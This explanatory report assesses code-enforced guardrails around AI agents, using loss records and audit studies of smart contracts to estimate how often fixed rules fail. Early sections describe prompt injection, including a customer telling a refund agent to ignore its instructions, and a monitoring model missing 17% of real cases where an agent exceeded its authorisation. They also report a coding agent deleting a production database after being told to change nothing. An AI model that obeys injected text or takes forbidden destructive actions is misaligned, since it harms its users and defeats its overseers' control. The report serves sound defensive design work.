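# How reliable are code-enforced guardrails around AI agents? Evidence from exploits of audited smart contracts

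## What a code-enforced guardrail is, and why smart contracts are evidence about it

A code-enforced guardrail, or guard for short, is ordinary program code that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can affect, and allows or blocks each of its actions by fixed rules. Developers build guards because they cannot fully predict what an AI model will do, and a rule in code applies whatever the model produces. Guards around AI agents are recent, so it is harder to establish how often they fail. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain and release it only by their own rules, have a longer record. Attackers have been taking money out of them since at least 2016, and much of the evidence about the attacks, the contracts' code and the reviews done before the attacks is public.

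### The agent, the tool call and the guard

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) distinguishes agents in this way from language models that mainly generate content. The model inside an agent only produces text. To make a payment, it outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its parameters. A surrounding program then carries out the request. A guard is code in that program that examines the request before the program carries it out.

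For example, an agent might pay a company's supplier invoices from an account holding $2 million. It reads the invoices that arrive by email and issues a tool call for each, giving the payee, the amount and the invoice number. On each call, the guard releases the money only if the payee is on an approved list and the payment would not bring the day's total above $10,000. If the agent has paid out $7,200 by noon, a $2,500 invoice from an approved supplier goes through and brings the total to $9,700. The guard then blocks a $400 invoice, because it would bring the total to $10,100. While the guard works, the company can lose at most $10,000 a day, and emptying the account would take 200 days. If the guard fails completely, the whole $2 million could go at once.

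Security engineers usually split this job in two. An "enforcement point" intercepts the request, and a "decision point" compares it with the stored policy and decides whether to grant it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) recommends this standard design for AI applications. The split lets a company change its payee list without touching the payment code. It also means that a guard has several parts, any of which can be at fault.

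### Why a fixed rule, and not an instruction or a judge

The easiest way to restrain the invoice agent would be to write the limit into its prompt, the text that instructs the model. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because compliance depends entirely on the model. In one incident Baracaldo describes, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing.

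In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms and had the database run them. Programmers can prevent this by passing in the typed text in a way that ensures the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, from which they predict what comes next. A sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice can therefore steer an agent much as its owner's instructions do. David C thinks this problem, called prompt injection, may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

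Agents can take unintended actions even without an attacker. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "email Mike" about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike.

In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) give an example similar to the invoice one, in which a customer with a $149 order tells a refund agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. They argue that a line in the prompt forbidding refunds above the order total is not enough, because an injection can bypass it and the model may behave differently after an update. A prompt that worked before an update is therefore weak evidence that it will work afterward.

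Another option is to have a second model judge each tool call, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does in its "auto mode". The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the developers remove the agent's explanations because a judge that reads persuasive excuses "can be talked into the wrong decision", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The judge let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its user's authorisation. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark by the user as consent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

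Such a judge can still be far better than a tired human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the judge caught 89%. A model can also consider context that no rule covers. But a judge that misses one dangerous command in nine cannot replace a code-enforced limit on an account holding $2 million.

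Persuasion has no effect on a fixed rule. The check on the daily limit compares two numbers and doesn't take the agent's reasons for wanting the payment as input. The same request on the same day's total always gets the same answer, so people can test the rule in advance. This protection holds only if the agent can't change the rule. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit separates a tool's arguments, which the model fills in, from a context that the developer can set. In the invoice example, the payee and the amount are arguments, and the approved list and the $10,000 limit belong in the context.

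A rule that nobody can argue with may still be the wrong rule. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wanted and sometimes a leak, and a simple rule has difficulty distinguishing the two. Even a well-chosen rule protects only under certain conditions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) sets out three for FORGE, a guard that treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. Every relevant action must pass through the guard before it takes effect, the facts the guard works from must be true, and the policy must express what its owner intended. For the invoice guard, a forgotten second route to the bank would break the first condition, a wrong running total the second, and a payee added to the list by mistake the third.

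### The main kinds of guard

A permission list specifies what the agent may do, or whom it may deal with, and blocks everything else or sends it for further review. Claude Code has a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own entries. A single broad entry can remove most of the list's protection. For example, an entry that allows any Python program allows nearly everything a computer can do. Anthropic treats such entries as practically equivalent to allowing every command, and Claude Code's auto mode ignores them.

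A policy engine checks each action against rules that can depend on amounts, context and history. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. FORGE also records which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks a message to an outside recipient only if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Models sometimes help write such policies. Baracaldo describes a system called Conseca in which a language model drafts a policy to fit the task and ordinary code enforces it, including any mistakes the model made.

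A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits a program's access to files, the network and the host machine. Saboo and Dong's refund agent writes code, which they run in a sandbox with no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second time limit. Sandboxes tend to block legitimate actions along with harmful ones. Palumbo and colleagues object that a sandbox that forbids all external email stops legitimate correspondence as well as leaks. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs its own configuration.

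A spending limit caps total payments, so it still applies when each payment looks harmless on its own. Enforcing it requires a reliable record of past payments. The invoice guard combines a spending limit with a permission list.

### Smart contracts and what surrounds them

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite past entries. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only according to its own rules. Its functions often test a condition before doing anything else. *Smart contract security*, a developers' guide on ethereum.org, gives the example of a vending machine contract whose withdrawal function first checks that the caller owns the machine. If the check fails, the whole transaction is void. The invoice guard works the same way. An untrusted party submits a request, and code tests it against fixed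 conditions to decide whether money moves.

A decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol is a financial service, such as an exchange or a lender, run by smart contracts. It may use a single contract or thousands (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Smart Contracts*).

Contracts often depend on information from outside their own blockchain. An oracle is a component that supplies this information, such as the market price of the collateral behind a loan. A bridge is a protocol that releases assets on one blockchain when it receives a message that someone has locked assets on another. If the message is false, the bridge releases assets that have no locked assets backing them. The invoice guard similarly depends on its record of the day's payments.

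The code of a deployed contract usually cannot change, but many protocols get around this by keeping the balances in one contract and the logic in another that an administrator can replace. Whoever can replace the logic controls the money. Two common safeguards are multisigs and timelocks. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign, such as three out of five. A timelock delays an approved change so that others can notice it and react before it takes effect.

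An audit is a paid review of a specific version of the code by outside specialists, so any later changes are unreviewed. It also covers only certain files and questions. An audit of a lender's contracts, for example, may leave out the oracle that supplies its prices or how the key holders look after their keys. According to Landsman and colleagues, auditors usually read the code, run automated tools on it, execute it in a test environment and consider whether users could profit by manipulating it. The developers then make repairs and the auditors test again, over weeks or sometimes months. The result is a list of findings, each with a severity grade and a note on its repair, rather than a general opinion that the code is sound. Auditors need no licence and follow no common standard. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, in *DeFi Auditing* (2023), had to piece together the methods of nine leading firms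 from 45 audit reports and the firms' websites. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audited" on a protocol's home page unless they know who reviewed which files, and when.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, with larger rewards for more serious ones. Bounties mostly take over from hired auditors after a protocol launches. Landsman and colleagues, who count bounty programmes as a decentralised form of audit, find that hired firms account for over 91% of audits before launch and bounty hunters for 77% of those after it.

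### Two meanings of "verified"

Etherscan, a widely used website for inspecting the Ethereum blockchain, labels many contracts "Verified" to show that their published source code does what the running program does. Programmers write a contract in readable source code, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. *Verifying smart contracts*, another ethereum.org guide, explains that a verifier recompiles the published source with the same settings and compares the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. Even when they match, comments and variable names may differ unless a stricter comparison also succeeds. *What is source code verification?*, from Sourcify, a service that performs these comparisons, warns that a verified contract may still be malicious or full of bugs.

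Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the code should do. One property in *Formal verification of smart contracts* is that a sender's balance is never lower than the amount to be sent. For the invoice guard, a natural property would be that the payments released on any day never total more than $10,000. A test can try particular sequences of payments, while a proof covers every possible sequence. But the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so a guard with a proven daily limit could still have the wrong payees on its list.

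When people in the industry call a contract verified, they usually mean that its source code has been checked against its bytecode and matches. A contract can pass this check without any proof or audit.

### Why DeFi is informative, and what residual risk means

A bank clerk may query an odd transfer, and the bank may be able to reverse it. A DeFi protocol relies mostly on its code to prevent improper payments. If the code permits a withdrawal, the withdrawal happens, and the money is rarely recovered. People have less chance to correct errors than in most financial systems, so when a contract pays out against its designers' intent, the loss is often evidence about the rules themselves.

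Smart contracts also take requests from strangers, some of them hostile. Anyone can call a contract's public functions, and they can often read its source code first. The sums involved give attackers a reason to search hard for flaws. In August 2021, one took about $600 million from PolyNetwork, a platform that moves assets between blockchains, and later returned most of it. Contract designers have therefore had to assume for years, as FORGE does about agents, that the other side may attempt anything the interface allows.

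The record of smart contract failures is also public. Transactions stay on the public ledger, many audit reports are published, and after a breach (when someone takes or moves assets, or otherwise acts, against the intent of the rules) security firms and the protocol's own developers often write up what went wrong. Landsman and colleagues assembled data on nearly 10,000 audit reports, thousands of protocols and more than 300 breaches. Because the data cover both breached and unbreached protocols, researchers can calculate a failure rate. A company's private guardrail differs from a public contract in several ways, but it rarely has a comparable record.

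Such a rate can help estimate residual risk, the chance and size of failure that remain after the guard has been reviewed and put into use. Residual risk equals the chance of a failure over some period times the loss if it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice guard has a 1% chance of failing completely in a given year. The residual risk is then 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000 a year. If the company leaves the guard unchanged but keeps only $100,000 in the account that the agent can reach, the residual risk drops to $1,000 a year.

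The chance of a loss and its size are worth stating separately, because their product can mislead. A certain loss of $20,000 every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million have the same expected yearly loss, but only the second could put the company out of business in an afternoon. David C also uses likelihood and impact, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the invoice agent, the size of the loss is easy to bound, since nobody can take more than the account holds. The chance of a loss is harder to estimate, and the DeFi loss records provide evidence about it.

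## Reading the loss records: what they count and which causes they show

A loss record is a list of breaches that gives the date, victim, amount and cause of each. Security companies, news sites and researchers keep such lists without a common standard. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), for example, lists a theft from Drift Protocol, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. Attackers took about $285 million on 1 April 2026, after spending six months deceiving the people who held the service's keys. The theft is a DeFi loss, but it is weak evidence about whether rules in code hold, because the attackers had obtained valid approvals and the contracts carried them out.

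To estimate a failure rate for guardrails from the loss records, readers need to know how the people who compile them choose events, value losses and assign causes.

### The choices behind each entry

Some loss records cover far more kinds of event than others. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, started from 242 entries on rekt.news, a site that reports crypto thefts, and kept 218. He removed rug pulls, in which a project's own developers disappear with the money, and entries without a credible theft amount. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) is broader and includes scams and phishing. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* counts only losses of DeFi protocols, so it leaves out centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold their customers' coins. These differences can change the totals substantially. CertiK records $2.47 billion of losses for the first half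 of 2025, more than the $2.36 billion that Beyer records for the whole year.

Valuing a loss also takes judgement, because stolen tokens may be impossible to sell at the quoted price. In June 2026 an automated trading program lost about $15 million according to its operator, or about $7.5 million according to an independent account. Hacken uses the operator's figure in its totals. Record keepers also differ on whether to subtract money that was later frozen or returned. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports a tally in which losses rose by 56.2% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, or by 10.9% after subtracting frozen and returned money.

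Causes are harder still to classify, because one exploit can fit several categories. On 18 April 2026 attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, the issuer of the rsETH token. They corrupted the data reaching the only verifier that approved transfers over its bridge, and the bridge released unbacked tokens. Hacken files this under access control and operations, and CertiK under wallet compromise. It could equally count as a bridge failure or a false input, or as a bad setting, since requiring a second verifier might have caught the false message.

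A loss record's categories don't always match its own figures. CertiK names KelpDAO and Drift as the main drivers of its wallet compromise category, which totals $444.5 million. But the two breaches together lost about $576 million, so CertiK must have counted at least one of them mostly or wholly in another category. Hacken lists TrustedVolumes among access control and operational failures, but its $6.7 million loss came from a missing check on who could add themselves as a signer, which looks like a fault in the code.

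### Totals for the first half of 2026

CertiK counts $1.316 billion lost in 344 incidents from January to June 2026. Hacken's two quarterly totals, $482.7 million and $764.0 million, add up to $1.247 billion. EconoTimes lists two lower totals, $972 million from 207 incidents and about $956 million from 182, without naming their sources. The first probably comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments, because CoinMarketCap's *Here's Why Security Audits Alone Aren't Enough to Protect Your Crypto* (2026) attributes the same breakdown of incidents and losses by cause to TRM Labs.

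A single theft could account for most of the gap between Hacken's total and the two lower ones. In the first quarter, a scammer tricked one person into giving up $282 million held in a hardware wallet, a device for storing keys. Hacken (2026) counted the theft in its first-quarter report. Without it, Hacken's half-year total would be $965 million, within 1% of both lower totals.

The tally of 207 incidents almost certainly leaves this theft out. Infrastructure and operational failures account for about 76% of the tally's losses, or $739 million. If the tally counted the theft outside that category, the two would total $1.02 billion, more than the whole tally. If it counted the theft inside the category, the theft, KelpDAO and Drift would total $859 million, more than the category holds. Leaving the theft out makes sense for a study of guards, because a person handed over a key and no contract's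 rules failed.

Adding Hacken's quarterly figures doesn't seem to count Drift's $285 million loss twice. The breach happened on the first day of the second quarter, but according to a footnote, Hacken's earlier report had attributed it to the first. Phishing and contract faults account for $392 million of the first-quarter figure, which leaves only about $90 million for everything else, much less than Drift's loss.

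Trackers' incident counts differ more than their dollar totals because there are many small breaches. For the second quarter, one tally in EconoTimes lists 222 incidents and $820 million in losses, while Hacken lists 67 incidents and $764 million. The longer list has more than three times as many incidents, but its losses are only 7% higher. In CertiK's data for the half-year, the median loss was $138,703 and the mean was $3.8 million. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties, counted 97 attacks in all of 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026), while CertiK counted 345 incidents in the first half of that year.

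So the average loss per breach could be $4 million or $25 million, depending on how many small incidents the record keeper included. The rate of breaches per protocol is just as sensitive to this choice, so it means little without a stated minimum loss.

### Beyer's comparison of audit findings with losses

Beyer's study is the broadest attempt to compare what auditors report with what attackers take. For the period from 1 January 2022 to 27 March 2026, it compares 23,818 findings from the published reports of 22 audit firms with the 218 breaches from rekt.news, which had losses of $7.76 billion.

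Beyer sorted the findings into about twenty categories in three steps. First, a program looked for telltale patterns in each finding's title. For findings that matched none, a second pass used the surrounding text of the report. A language model then reclassified the most serious findings and classified those still left over, after which 7.9% remained in a category called "Other". Each breach received one main cause from Beyer's own list rather than from the wording on rekt.news.

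In the comparison, access control means the checks on who may call which function. In a replay attack, someone reuses an old approval. Reentrancy is a fault that lets an attacker's contract call back into the victim contract before the victim has updated its records. A borrower takes and repays a flash loan within one transaction, so almost anyone can briefly control a large sum. A supply-chain attack goes through something the victim depends on, such as a cloud service, and a governance attack goes through a protocol's voting system.

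| Main cause | Share of audit findings | Breaches | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | negligible | 45 | $1,894M | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | negligible | 12 | $1,511M | 19.5% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 30 | $994M | 12.8% |
| Oracle or price manipulation | 4.3% | 43 | $666M | 8.6% |
| Bridge faults | 3.7% | 4 | $593M | 7.6% |
| Signature and replay faults | 3.3% | 2 | $516M | 6.6% |
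| Logic errors | 14.6% | 37 | $298M | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic errors | 5.4% | 7 | $288M | 3.7% |
| Flash loans | not listed | 5 | $266M | 3.4% |
| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 14 | $256M | 3.3% |
| Supply chain | negligible | 7 | $243M | 3.1% |
| Governance attacks | not listed | 5 | $206M | 2.7% |
| Code quality | 13.0% | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Input validation | 10.0% | not listed | not listed | not listed |
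| Initialisation and upgrades | 7.3% | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Logic errors, code quality and input validation account for 37.6% of the findings but 3.8% of the losses. Stolen keys, phishing and supply-chain attacks account for about 47% of the losses but almost none of the findings. Beyer groups these last three causes with governance attacks as "human-vector" and attributes 49.6% of the losses and 69 of the 218 breaches to the four together.

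The two columns would differ even more if audits worked perfectly. Developers get the chance to repair every fault that an auditor reports, so the faults that auditors often find would never cause a loss. The data therefore can't show that auditors look for the wrong things, and Beyer doesn't conclude that they do. Stolen keys are nearly absent from the findings because auditors read source code, which doesn't contain the keys.

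The categories also overlap, which makes single rows of the table unreliable. The thieves who took $190 million from the Nomad bridge in 2022 exploited a mistake in how its developers had initialised a signature check. Beyer's loss table puts Nomad under signature faults, so the lack of a loss figure for initialisation doesn't mean that such mistakes caused no losses. Similarly, a flash loan funds an attack, but the fault that makes the attack profitable must lie elsewhere.

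Earlier research supports the distinction between finding faults and preventing losses. Groce and colleagues, in *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), sorted 246 defects from 23 professional audits and judged that nearly half were unlikely ever to be found by automated tools. Beyer cites two further studies. Perez and Livshits (2021) found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Chaliasos and colleagues (2024) checked five widely used tools against 127 major attacks and found that the tools would have prevented only a minority.

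### Testing the human share

Beyer attributes $502 million of losses in 2022 to human causes. In March of that year, thieves took $624 million from Ronin, a bridge, after gaining control of five of the nine keys that approved its transfers. That is more than the category's total for the year, so Beyer must have classed the theft elsewhere. One passage groups Ronin with breaches that had contract-level or signature-level causes, but another calls it a key compromise and "not a contract-layer event".

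Counting Ronin as a human-caused loss raises the human total from $3,849 million to $4,473 million, or from 49.6% to 57.6% of all losses. The human share still rises to 66% in 2023, but from 39% in 2022 instead of Beyer's 17%.

The correction probably affects another of Beyer's conclusions, that access control is the only category in the top four for both findings and losses. Among the non-human categories, only access control and oracle manipulation are large enough to contain Ronin. Access control is more likely, because putting Ronin under oracle manipulation would leave just $42 million for that category's 42 other breaches. Without Ronin, access control would fall from $994 million to $370 million in losses and from third place to sixth, so no category would be in the top four for both.

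Oak Security's *The State of Web3 Security 2022* (2026), a summary from Beyer's own firm, attributes 52% of "user-fund losses" to human causes. Other sources give higher figures, but they cover different periods and use different definitions. Bonuccelli, in *Beyond the Audit*, attributes two-thirds of the money lost in a sample of 135 hacks to operational failures. The tally of 207 incidents gives a share of 76% for the first half of 2026, and Hacken gives 88.3% for the second quarter, when KelpDAO and Drift alone accounted for three-quarters of the losses.

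The sources agree much more closely on how often contract code is at fault. It accounts for 44 of Hacken's 67 incidents in the second quarter (66%), 204 of CertiK's 344 in the half-year (59%) and 125 of the 207 in a tally that is probably TRM Labs' (60%). Yet in Hacken's data, the 44 contract breaches accounted for only $87.7 million, about 11% of the quarter's losses.

For assessing a guardrail, the number of breaches matters at least as much as the amount stolen. A $200,000 breach shows that a rule failed just as surely as a $200 million one, and the size of the theft depends largely on how much the contract held. But counts also have a weakness, because they mix carefully reviewed contracts with hastily written ones that no auditor saw.

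### How few breaches decide the totals

Eight breaches account for 50.6% of the losses in Beyer's data, and twenty account for 71.4%. The other 198 share less than 29%. The losses that Beyer gives for individual victims identify the eight:

| Victim | Loss | Cause in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit | $1,430M | phishing of signers |
| Ronin | $624M | stolen keys |
| BNB Bridge | $586M | false proof accepted |
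| Wormhole | $326M | fault in a signature check |
| DMM Bitcoin | $304M | stolen keys |
| WazirX | $235M | compromised signing process |
| Cetus | $223M | arithmetic error |
| Mixin Network | $200M | stolen cloud credentials |

Five of the eight had human causes, and those five accounted for 71% of the money. Because so few events make up half the total, a change to any one of them can alter the ranking of causes. Phishing ranks second in Beyer's table with $1,511 million, and Bybit accounts for all but $81 million of this. Without Bybit, phishing would rank last of the twelve causes. BNB Bridge accounts for all but about $7 million of the $593 million lost in the four breaches under "bridge faults".

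Removing Bybit also lowers the overall human share, to 38% if Ronin stays where Beyer put it and to 48% if Ronin counts as a key theft. Beyer's 49.6% is therefore better read as a range from 38% to 58%, depending on how two breaches are treated. The share of breaches with a human cause varies far less, at 32% under either classification of Ronin and barely different without Bybit.

Other sources show a similar concentration. The top five breaches accounted for 62% of the stolen money in Immunefi's data, according to The Block. Beyer warns that averages mislead when losses are this concentrated. The mean phishing loss was $126 million and the median was $6.5 million, so a company that budgets for the mean would set aside too much in most cases and far too little in the worst one.

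### What "audited" means

Of Beyer's 218 breaches, 105 hit protocols that had published at least one audit beforehand. These audited victims lost about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the total. They include Bybit, although auditors had reviewed only the underlying contract, not the interface its staff used to approve transfers. Without Bybit, audited victims make up 48% of the breaches and 45% of the losses, so their disproportionate share of losses in the full data is due to this one theft.

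CoinGecko, a company that tracks crypto prices, reports higher numbers in its *2026 State of Crypto Security Report* (2026), which covers 245 breaches from January 2025 to July 2026 with losses of $3.63 billion. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion as Attacks Outrun Audits* (2026), 147 of the victims, or 60%, had completed independent audits, and they accounted for 88.44% of the losses. The victims without audits lost only about $420 million, so CoinGecko must count Bybit among the audited ones. Without Bybit, the audited victims' share of the losses falls from 88% to about 81%.

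Beyer's audited share for nearly the same period is half as large. In 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, 22 of 74 victims (30%) had audits. Halborn, a security firm, studied the 100 largest DeFi hacks from 2014 to 2024 and found that only 20% of the hacked protocols had audits. Those protocols accounted for 10.8% of the losses.

| Study | Period | Victims with audits | Their share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
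| Halborn | 2014 to 2024 | 20% | 10.8% |
| Beyer | 2022 to March 2026 | 48% | 55% |
| CoinGecko | January 2025 to July 2026 | 60% | 88% |

Audits became more common over these years, which may explain part of the rise but not why Beyer and CoinGecko differ by a factor of two for the same months. They must be defining "audited" differently. A record keeper might count any audit the company ever bought, only a public one, or only one that covered the contract the attackers used. Under the loosest definition, nearly every established protocol is audited, so the label carries almost no information about the code that failed.

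Whichever meaning one uses, the share of victims with audits can't show whether audits help. If 60% of victims had audits, audited protocols would be breached less often than the rest if 90% of all protocols had audits, but more often if only 30% did. The loss records don't include the number of protocols that nobody breached.

### How many breaches came through reviewed code

A more useful figure for guards is the share of breaches caused by an in-scope flaw, meaning one in code the auditors reviewed. CoinGecko puts it at about 11%, but news accounts disagree on what it is a percentage of. dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks* applies it to attacks on audited projects, which would mean about 16 breaches. Crowdfund Insider and 채 (2026), in *보안감사 통과한 프로토콜이 오히려 해킹 피해 88.44% 차지…19개월간 36억 달러 증발*, apply it to all incidents, which would mean 27.

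Both accounts that refer to all incidents put the losses from in-scope flaws at $396 million. This is also 11% of the $3.63 billion total, so the percentage may originally have been a share of losses. CoinGecko's headline statement that most attacks "fall beyond the conventional audit scope" is consistent with all three readings.

The $396 million total is the most reliable of these figures, though it too depends on a few large breaches. The Korean account lists losses of $223 million at Cetus and $128 million at Balancer, another exchange. If CoinGecko counts both as in-scope flaws, they make up $351 million of the total, leaving $45 million for all the other cases combined. Until the number of breaches can be checked against CoinGecko's underlying list, 16 to 27 in 19 months is a fair range.

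In-scope flaws, which were in code that auditors had read, accounted for 11 per cent of all losses but just over half of the losses from attacks on smart contracts. CoinGecko counted 135 such attacks, with losses of about $777 million, according to dev.ua.

Beyer's evidence on the same question is a list of the twelve largest breaches of audited protocols. Beyer places nine of them outside the normal scope of an audit and attributes the other three, Nomad, Euler and Qubit, to faults in code. The causes given in the list instead put eight outside that scope and four down to code, because Fei/Rari, a lending platform that lost $80 million to reentrancy, was also clearly a code fault. The four code faults accounted for $547 million of the $3.35 billion lost in the twelve breaches, or 16%.

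Two of the remaining eight could arguably be classed as faults in code. BNB Bridge paid out because its software accepted a proof that it should have rejected, and Beanstalk lost $181 million when an attacker used borrowed votes to win a binding vote. Counting both would raise the code's share from 16% to 39%. The list also omits Cetus and Balancer, which were breached in 2025 after auditors had reviewed their code. Adding only those two would raise the share from 16% to 24%.

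Some faults in code fall outside the scope of an audit. Beyer notes that in the Nomad, Euler and Qubit cases the faulty version came after the audit, lay outside the agreed scope or involved a path that the reviewers had not fully explored. Only the last is a failure of the review itself, because in the other two the auditors never examined the code that failed, or at least nobody had asked them to.

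### Hacken's findings against its losses

Hacken made a smaller comparison using its own audits from the first half of 2026. The most common findings were inverted logic and calculation errors, at 22%. Hacken describes these as checks that are present but wrong. The code has the right structure but, for example, a condition is reversed, so someone reading it superficially would miss the error. Exposure to front-running came next, at 18%. In front-running, someone sees a pending transaction and profits by getting in ahead of it. Faults that corrupt a contract's records or permanently lock up its money made up 16%.

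Bridge and cross-chain faults were among the rarest findings, at 7%, but they caused the largest losses of any kind of contract fault in the second quarter. Seven breaches lost $32.8 million, or 37% of the losses from contract faults. In most of the seven, a verifier failed to check that the value claimed for a transfer matched its real value. Logic and validation errors caused the second-largest losses, with $28.5 million across eleven breaches.

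One firm's clients over six months are a narrow sample, and most of the protocols that lost money were not in it. Still, the two lists differ in that permanently locked money doesn't appear among the losses, because no thief gains from it. Records of theft therefore omit failures in which the rules block what they should allow. An invoice guard that wrongly refused every payment would be useless to the company, but a loss record built on the DeFi model would not list it.

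Hacken's first-quarter report also shows how a label can distort the lesson of a breach. It lists Resolv Labs, which had 18 audits, among six audited protocols that attackers exploited, and presents the six as evidence of the gap between code review and continuous security. Elsewhere it treats the Resolv breach as a key compromise. If a stolen key was the cause, the number of audits is irrelevant, because reading the contracts again would not have shown an auditor who had access to the key.

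### The kinds of fault that audits miss

Besides key handling, Beyer lists several things that a conventional audit leaves out: the environment in which the code runs, the systems that build and publish the software, the website that users see and the outside components that the code depends on. Hacken describes another gap, old contracts that no longer appear on a protocol's website but still hold money and accept calls. New audits, monitoring and bug bounties cover the current version, so nothing protects the old one. CertiK has found that a growing share of attacks target contracts more than a year old.

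The table below sorts these gaps into six classes, with examples from Beyer, Hacken, CoinGecko and dev.ua. The last column applies each class to the invoice guard, which limits an agent to $10,000 a day and a list of approved payees. Large breaches often involve more than one class. Drift's attackers, for instance, needed approvals from its signers, but they also benefited from the multisig's settings, which included no timelock.

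| Class of fault | How it defeats the rules | Example | In the invoice guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors inside reviewed code | Auditors read the faulty code and miss the fault | In-scope flaws cost about $396M in 19 months | The check compares the limit with the latest payment, not the day's total |
| Later changes and old versions | The code in use is not the code that auditors last reviewed | Thetanuts lost $2.1M from an old vault that had gone unreviewed since its original audit | A retired payment route still reaches the bank |
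| Settings | Sound code runs with weak parameters | Drift's multisig had no timelock; loss $285M | Someone enters the limit as $100,000 |
| False inputs | The code applies the right rule to a false fact | KelpDAO's bridge acted on a false message; loss $292M | The running total omits some payments |
| Keys and signers | An attacker obtains the authority to approve actions | Thieves controlled five of Ronin's nine keys; loss $624M | A thief uses the administrator's password to add a payee |
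| Compilers and other tools | A program that builds, displays or delivers the code changes its effect | Bybit's staff saw one transaction and signed another; loss about $1.4B | The approval screen shows the wrong payee |

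## How often audited protocols are breached

Someone about to rely on an audited guard needs to know what share of audited protocols are breached. The loss records instead show what share of breached protocols had audits. Calculating the first share requires the total number of audited protocols, including those that were never breached.

### Why the denominator matters

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) counts both the protocols that attackers breached and those that survived, up to April 2022. Of the 776 protocols in the comparison, 563 (73%) had audits. Attackers breached 56 protocols, of which 23 (41%) had audits. They therefore breached 4.1% of the audited protocols, compared with 15.5% of the unaudited ones (33 of 213).

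Zhou and colleagues compared raw rates, so their result doesn't show that audits caused the difference. Developers who pay for an audit may also write more careful code or look after their keys better. DL News describes a test with the same problem, in which the firm Exponential found a 68% greater chance of hacks and other bad events at protocols without a published audit. One of Exponential's examples is Ronin, which launched without an audit, but a code review probably wouldn't have stopped thieves who controlled its keys.

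Beyer concludes that audits are "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete". The loss records support the claim that audits are incomplete, but they can't show whether audits are effective, because they don't include breaches that audits prevented.

### A study of 4,108 protocols

The largest study to report breaches as a share of all the protocols it covers is by Landsman and colleagues. It covers 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, 46% of which had hired an auditor before launch. About 200 of the 4,108 (4.9%) were breached. A summary table gives 4%, which is the share breached within six months of launch, according to the text. The two figures are consistent, because nearly 80% of the breaches came within 180 days of launch, and 80% of 4.9% is 3.9%.

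Most of these protocols were small. One day after launch, half held less than about $320,000, although a few large ones pulled the mean up to $22 million. Attackers may ignore a protocol with little to steal, and record keepers may miss a small theft, so the measured rate could be too low for protocols that hold large sums. Lists of protocols are also incomplete. Knechel, Maex and Park started with 267 breaches in *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* and dropped 208 because the victims were missing from the two directories they used.

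Landsman and colleagues first compared audited and unaudited protocols, controlling for features such as deposits, type of service and launch month. Audited protocols had 36% higher odds of a breach, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The likely reason is that riskier protocols are more likely to hire auditors. About 25% of audited protocols relied on an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. The typical audited protocol also held about four times as much money as the typical unaudited one. Landsman and colleagues compare audits to police stations, which are more common in neighbourhoods with more crime but don't cause it.

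For a fairer comparison, they paired each of 1,425 audited protocols with an unaudited one that was similar in these respects. The difference then shrank to 16% higher odds of a breach for the audited group, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 18% lower to 62% higher). If a protocol had a 5% chance of a breach without an audit, that interval would put its chance with one between 4.2% and 7.9%. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but the fourfold difference in Zhou and colleagues' data is well outside the interval.

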